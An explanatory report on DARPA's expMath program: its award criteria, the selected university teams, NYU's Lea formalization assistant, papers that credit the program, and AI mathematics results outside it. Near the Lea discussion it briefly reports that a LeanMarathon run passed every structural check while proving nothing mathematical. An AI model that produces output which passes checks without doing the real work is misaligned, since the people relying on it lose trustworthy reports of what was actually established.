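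Sharing is awkward for the TA2 teams because they have to keep test problems from the teams they are testing, at least until the test is over. The general wording makes no explicit exception for this, but they could probably rely on the condition that an exchange must be necessary for the work. DARPA also wanted evaluation systems that others could easily use after the program. Because published problems can end up in training data, a TA2 team would have to either keep adding new ones or publish its methods and keep some problems private.

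### How DARPA judged proposals

DARPA listed three criteria in descending order of importance, without giving their weights:

1. **Scientific and technical merit.** The approach had to be innovative and feasible, with evidence that it could meet the program's targets and a plan for the main risks.
2. **Contribution to DARPA's mission.** This covered the benefit to national security as well as the intellectual property terms.
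3. **Realistic costs.** Reviewers would check whether the budget matched the proposed work.

The cheapest bid had no advantage on the last criterion, and a bid that was too low could count against a team because it might show that the team had misjudged the effort.

The demands of the first criterion can conflict, since the most innovative ideas are often the hardest to support with evidence. When an applicant asked whether DARPA preferred a feasible project or an ambitious one, DARPA answered that a proposal "should be both" and that reviewers would assess feasibility. The BAA also excluded research that would mainly bring "evolutionary improvements". These conditions favored teams that already had early results with an unusual method over newcomers with only an idea, though a newcomer could still submit an abstract and get a free opinion on it.

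Applicants had to keep their offers open for at least 120 days. For a proposal sent on July 15, 2025, the minimum period ended on November 12, about four months before the kickoff meeting.

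## The teams selected in 2026 and what they have produced

DARPA took eight months to turn proposals into awards. Its contract with the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) runs from March 18, 2026, to March 18, 2029, starting eleven weeks after the date applicants had budgeted for. HigherGov's *HR001126CE054* (2026), a copy of the federal contract record, lists 43 bids and a maximum contract value of $5,046,736. UCLA and New York University (NYU) announced that DARPA had selected 13 teams. If the 43 bids cover both technical areas, about three in ten proposals succeeded.

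UCLA Samueli Newsroom's *UCLA Team Awarded $5 Million DARPA Contract to Develop AI* (2026) describes the 13 teams as "university-based" and gives March 21 as the date of selection. That was a Saturday, three days after UCLA's contract began, so it may be the date of an announcement. The article also calls the money a "grant", although DARPA did not offer grants. The contract reimburses UCLA's costs and pays no fee. When HigherGov copied the contract record, DARPA had committed about $443,000, or 9% of the maximum.

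The program page, DARPA's *expMath*, does not name any of the teams. Announcements by the universities identify four, which leaves nine unidentified.

| Lead university | Partner | Leader | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA (project ALPHA) | None named | Wei Wang | Up to $5.05 million |
| Maryland (project GENIUS) | MIT | Mohammad Hajiaghayi | $2.6 million |
| UC Irvine | University of Southern California (USC) | Jesse Wolfson | $2.6 million |
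| NYU | Oklahoma State | Claudio Silva | Not announced |

The three known awards average $3.4 million. At that rate, all 13 would cost about $44 million, but this is a rough guess because UCLA's award is nearly twice the size of the other two.

A group at Caltech may be a fifth team. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Sparse-Reward Search in Commutative Algebra* (2026) acknowledges DARPA cooperative agreement HR0011262E017, which is numbered in the same pattern as NYU's agreement, HR0011262E029. One author, M.T., also had support from a Caltech physics institute and may be Michele Tarquini, a member of the Caltech MathAI team with Sergei Gukov. But the acknowledgments don't mention expMath, and DARPA could have paid for the work through another program.

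### The four known projects

None of the four announcements includes the team's technical area. UCLA's ALPHA and Maryland's GENIUS come closest to the system the BAA described. ALPHA is meant to split theorems into lemmas, suggest new proof strategies and translate between prose and formal proofs in all three fields DARPA named. The UCLA team plans to release it as open-source software that works with the proof assistants Lean and Isabelle. Wang, a computer scientist, leads the team, which includes the mathematicians Terence Tao and Andrea Bertozzi.

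In UCLA Mathematics' *UCLA Research Team Signs $5M Contract with DARPA for AI Research*, Tao said that decomposing and formalizing proofs at scale could create "many new ways we can use the mathematical literature", which is a different aim from proving theorems faster. A mathematician may need a lemma from a 1970s paper in another subject, but at present has to know it exists and recognize it in unfamiliar notation. A large collection of formal lemmas would make it easier to find.

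The GENIUS team wants to train AI on the parts of mathematical work that papers leave out. In Maryland Today's *UMD to Lead DARPA-Funded Effort to Accelerate Mathematical Discovery With AI*, Hajiaghayi called these parts, which include failed attempts and ways of dividing up a problem, the "hidden scaffolding". A published proof contains only the lemmas that worked, so a model trained on papers gets few examples of how to choose between a good lemma and a bad one that looks promising. This data is hard to get because mathematicians seldom write up their failures. The team also includes Reza Ghanadan of Maryland, Erik Demaine and Ankur Moitra of MIT, and eight to ten graduate students.

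UC Irvine and USC will measure how AI affects mathematicians' work. Twice a year for three years, about 20 mathematicians will meet for a four-day workshop and try to solve open problems in small teams while the researchers monitor them. Wolfson said that testing whether AI speeds up research "isn't going to look like giving it problems with known answers". He is working with Aravind Asok, a USC mathematician, and Alexa McLain, a research fellow in logic and philosophy at Irvine. A repost of the university's release, UC Irvine News' *UC Irvine, USC receive $2.6 million DARPA grant for AI*, is dated May 18, 2025, but the year should be 2026, because proposals were not yet due on that date and UCI Mathematics (2026) posted its congratulations on May 19, 2026.

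This design avoids the main weakness of DARPA's hidden-lemma test, where the proof is already known, but it will be hard to get a clear answer from it. Four days is a short time for an open problem, and a team may make progress because of its members rather than its software. To tell which, the researchers would need similar teams working without AI. With four people to a team, the six workshops would produce about 30 teams, or 15 with AI and 15 without. The AI models will also change a great deal between the first workshop and the last.

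In the NYU project, Silva and Chinmay Hegde plan to build software that translates between Lean and LaTeX, the typesetting system in which mathematicians write papers. They also intend it to learn how individual mathematicians write and reason. According to NYU Tandon's *NYU to Participate in Federal Effort to Build AI Collaborator for Mathematics*, an expert now needs between a day and several weeks to formalize a page. At a page a day, a 30-page paper would take six working weeks.

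NYU's project is formally titled *A Human-Centered Framework for AI-Mathematician Collaboration in Research-Level Mathematics*. DARPA had told applicants that it would not study such collaboration, yet two of the four known projects now do something close to that. Either DARPA changed its mind or its reviewers took the rule to apply only to the program's official tests.

### The kickoff meeting

More than 130 people attended the kickoff in Arlington, Virginia, including winners of the Fields Medal and the Turing Award, the highest honors in mathematics and computer science. DARPA's program page dates the meeting to March 2025, but this must be a mistake for March 2026, because the agency had not yet issued the solicitation or selected any teams in March 2025.

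DARPA posted talks by five companies: Harmonic, Axiom, Math Inc., Principia Labs and Logical Intelligence. Harmonic's chief executive, Tudor Achim, spoke about formal verification, and Jesse Han of Math Inc. gave the longest of the five talks, at 31 minutes. DARPA described four of the talks as explaining how a company's technology or approach was "relevant for expMath performers". This wording suggests that the companies were offering tools to the performers and were not performers themselves. They could still be subcontractors, but DARPA does not describe any of them as such.

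### Lea

The November 2026 paper on Lea, NYU's formalization software, is the most detailed account of anything built with expMath funding. Patel and colleagues cite a survey in which two thirds of respondents wanted to control the strategy themselves and leave the routine work to the machine, and Lea divides the work in the same way.

A project in Lea has a "blueprint", a diagram of the definitions and lemmas that a theorem needs and how they depend on each other. A lemma is ready for work once Lea has finished everything it depends on. The main AI agent can then pass small jobs to sub-agents, each with its own limits. For example, one kind can only search for existing results, while another can edit a proof and keep checking it with Lean. Lea records every step and whether the mathematician or the AI took it.

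Mathematicians can use Lea in two ways. LeaChat is a website that shows the conversation next to the Lean code, and the user can edit the code while the agent works. LeaOverleaf works inside Overleaf, an online editor for LaTeX. The author marks a theorem with a hidden comment, and Lea formalizes it and reports the result in the document. If the author later rewords the theorem, Lea marks the old formalization as out of date.

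Patel and colleagues illustrate this with the statement that if d divides n, then d ≤ n. Lea reports it as "disproved" because every whole number divides 0, so d = 5 and n = 0 is a counterexample. After the author adds the condition n ≥ 1, the next attempt succeeds. The mistake was in the paper, not the code. A mathematician would consider it trivial, but drafts often omit such conditions, and finding them may be one of the more practical uses of formalization.

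The only full test in the paper concerns partitions, the ways of writing a number as a sum of positive whole numbers when order doesn't matter. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3+1, 2+2, 2+1+1 and 1+1+1+1. If each part is drawn as a row of dots, with the longest row on top, the largest square of dots that fits in the top left corner is the partition's Durfee square. This square has side 2 for 2+2 and side 1 for the other four partitions.

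Removing a square of side s leaves two smaller partitions, one to its right with at most s parts and one below it with no part larger than s. Flipping a diagram across its diagonal turns one kind into the other, so there are equally many of each. Writing p(n) for the number of partitions of n, this gives the formula:

p(0) + p(1)X + p(2)X² + … = the sum over s = 0, 1, 2, … of X^(s²) / [(1 − X)(1 − X²)…(1 − X^s)]²

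For n = 4, the s = 1 term is 4 and the s = 2 term is 1, which gives the correct total of 5. The argument takes a few lines on paper, but Mathlib had no definition of Durfee squares or the dot diagrams.

A mathematician outlined the proof in a few chat messages, and Lea produced a complete Lean version using OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The work took three sessions, 38 calls to sub-agents and 24.7 million tokens (the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes). The mathematician sent 28 messages, mostly to approve a definition or approach that Lea had proposed. At one point Lea proposed a different theorem from the one the mathematician wanted, although an earlier message had stated the intended theorem in full.

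This evidence is thin because the theorem is classical, the mathematician supplied the idea of the proof, and Patel and colleagues did not compare Lea with other tools. They also give no working time to compare with DARPA's target of a 100-fold speedup. More autonomous systems have produced more results. By Patel and colleagues' account, Numina-Lean-Agent solved all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, and LeanMarathon proved 258 lemmas toward seven research-level results. But one LeanMarathon run passed every structural check and established nothing mathematical, because Mathlib lacked the theory it needed. A mathematician following the work in Lea would have had a better chance of noticing this. That is a reasonable argument for Lea's design, but the advantage has not yet been measured.

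### Other papers from the program

Eduardo Teixeira of Oklahoma State University, a mathematician on the NYU team, co-wrote at least five papers in 2026 that credit the project. The papers are in pure analysis, and most concern how large a polynomial's coefficients can be relative to the polynomial's largest value.

Pellegrino and Teixeira (2026), in *Hardy-Littlewood Constants Beyond Polarization*, proved a limit on how large a polynomial's coefficients can be relative to its values. If every term has degree m, and the m-th powers of the variables have absolute values adding up to at most 1, then no coefficient is more than m times the polynomial's largest absolute value. For example, if |x|² + |y|² is at most 1, then |xy| is at most 1/2, so the coefficient of xy, which is 1, is twice the largest value. The product of m variables reaches the limit, so the bound cannot be improved.

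The mathematicians used OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol to stress-test their ideas. For *Typical Bohnenblust–Hille Ratios* (2026), the model also helped examine parameter ranges and refine estimates, but the mathematicians came up with the central ideas and directed the work. For *Rigidity of Exact Contractivity in the Complex Polynomial Bohnenblust–Hille Inequality* (2026), ChatGPT's tasks included exploratory calculations, consistency checks and editing. *The Geometry of Real Anisotropic Bohnenblust–Hille Constants* (2026) acknowledges discussions with four of the NYU researchers.

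Lea, the NYU team's own software, checked several of the proofs in *Symmetric Kahane–Salem–Zygmund Inequalities and the Supremum Norm* (Pellegrino, Raposo and Teixeira, 2026). The paper studies how small the values of an expression can stay when its coefficients are all +1 or −1 and must also be symmetric. It removes a factor of √m from the best earlier bound, where m is the number of vectors that go into the expression. By the authors' accounts, AI served as an assistant and a checker in these papers, a much smaller role than that of the co-author DARPA wants. Most of the help came from a commercial chatbot that the authors could have used without the program.

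ExpMath partly funded *Beyond the Library* (2026), which presents a system of AI agents for formalizing research mathematics. The paper may come from GENIUS, since another of its grants is for algorithms and game theory, which is close to Hajiaghayi's field. All six of ALPHA's investigators helped write *From Solvers to Research*, the July 2026 paper on AI and formal mathematics.

The program's first six-monthly test would have fallen around September 2026, counting from the start of UCLA's contract. DARPA's program page has no results from it.

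### AI mathematics outside the program

Meanwhile, AI companies have solved two of the three famous problems with which DARPA defined its fields. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, showing that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that month, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. In November, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that the equations can produce infinite speeds even without an outside force, which Tao discussed on his blog.

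Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came the same month. Martin Bridson, who doubted in 2025 that AI was anywhere near such problems, now has to decide with the Clay Mathematics Institute who should get the $1 million. According to AIAIAI.FYI, he told the BBC that the prize rules predate AI. P versus NP is still open, but in October OpenAI's AI refuted a related conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which said that a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, takes exponentially long to solve. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, explains the result. The new method is faster than the hypothesis allowed, but not fast enough to settle P versus NP.

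NYU's April 2026 announcement still listed Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis among problems that had "resisted generations of mathematicians". The teams also can't match the companies' scale. OpenAI's agents did about 100 years of machine work if they all ran for the full 88 hours. HigherGov estimates that UCLA's contract pays for the equivalent of eight full-time people.

If DARPA's complaint in the BAA about "purely statistical approaches" meant that large language models could not do research-level mathematics without a new theory of abstraction, these results proved it wrong within 18 months. The mistake was common. A Quanta Magazine reporter who began looking into the subject in the fall of 2025 also expected AI to have a limited effect on mathematics, and was surprised. DARPA was right about the value of formalization, but the expMath teams now depend on the kind of model it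 criticized, and Lea ran on one in its main test.

A weaker form of DARPA's complaint is that such systems would not produce ideas that people can understand and reuse. Solving a problem does not answer this, because a proof can be correct and still teach mathematicians very little. The companies also have more reason to announce another famous result than to spend months explaining the last one. ALPHA's plan to make the existing literature easier to use could therefore be more useful now than when UCLA proposed it, since there will be far more literature.

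The case for public money is strongest in evaluation. The organizers of First Proof found some of the AI solutions in their first round "nearly impossible to vet", according to Harvard Mathematics. They also had trouble telling how much of the work the AI had done alone. Companies have a stake in the answer, and a study like UC Irvine's does not depend on them to publish it.

The case is weaker for formalization tools. Someone has to check that formal statements mean what mathematicians think they mean, and to keep shared libraries open and maintained. At a National Academies (2026) meeting in July, which Tao opened, the mathematician Ken Ono gave a talk on formally verified knowledge as "infrastructure" for mathematics, science and technology. Governments often pay for infrastructure because no single user has enough reason to. But the money could also come from sources other than DARPA.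 In October the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort, about three times the size of UCLA's contract, to help mathematicians deal with AI. The companies are also formalizing mathematics themselves. *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) cites a September article by Anthropic called *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*. DARPA had used that theorem to show how slowly mathematicians find and repair their mistakes.
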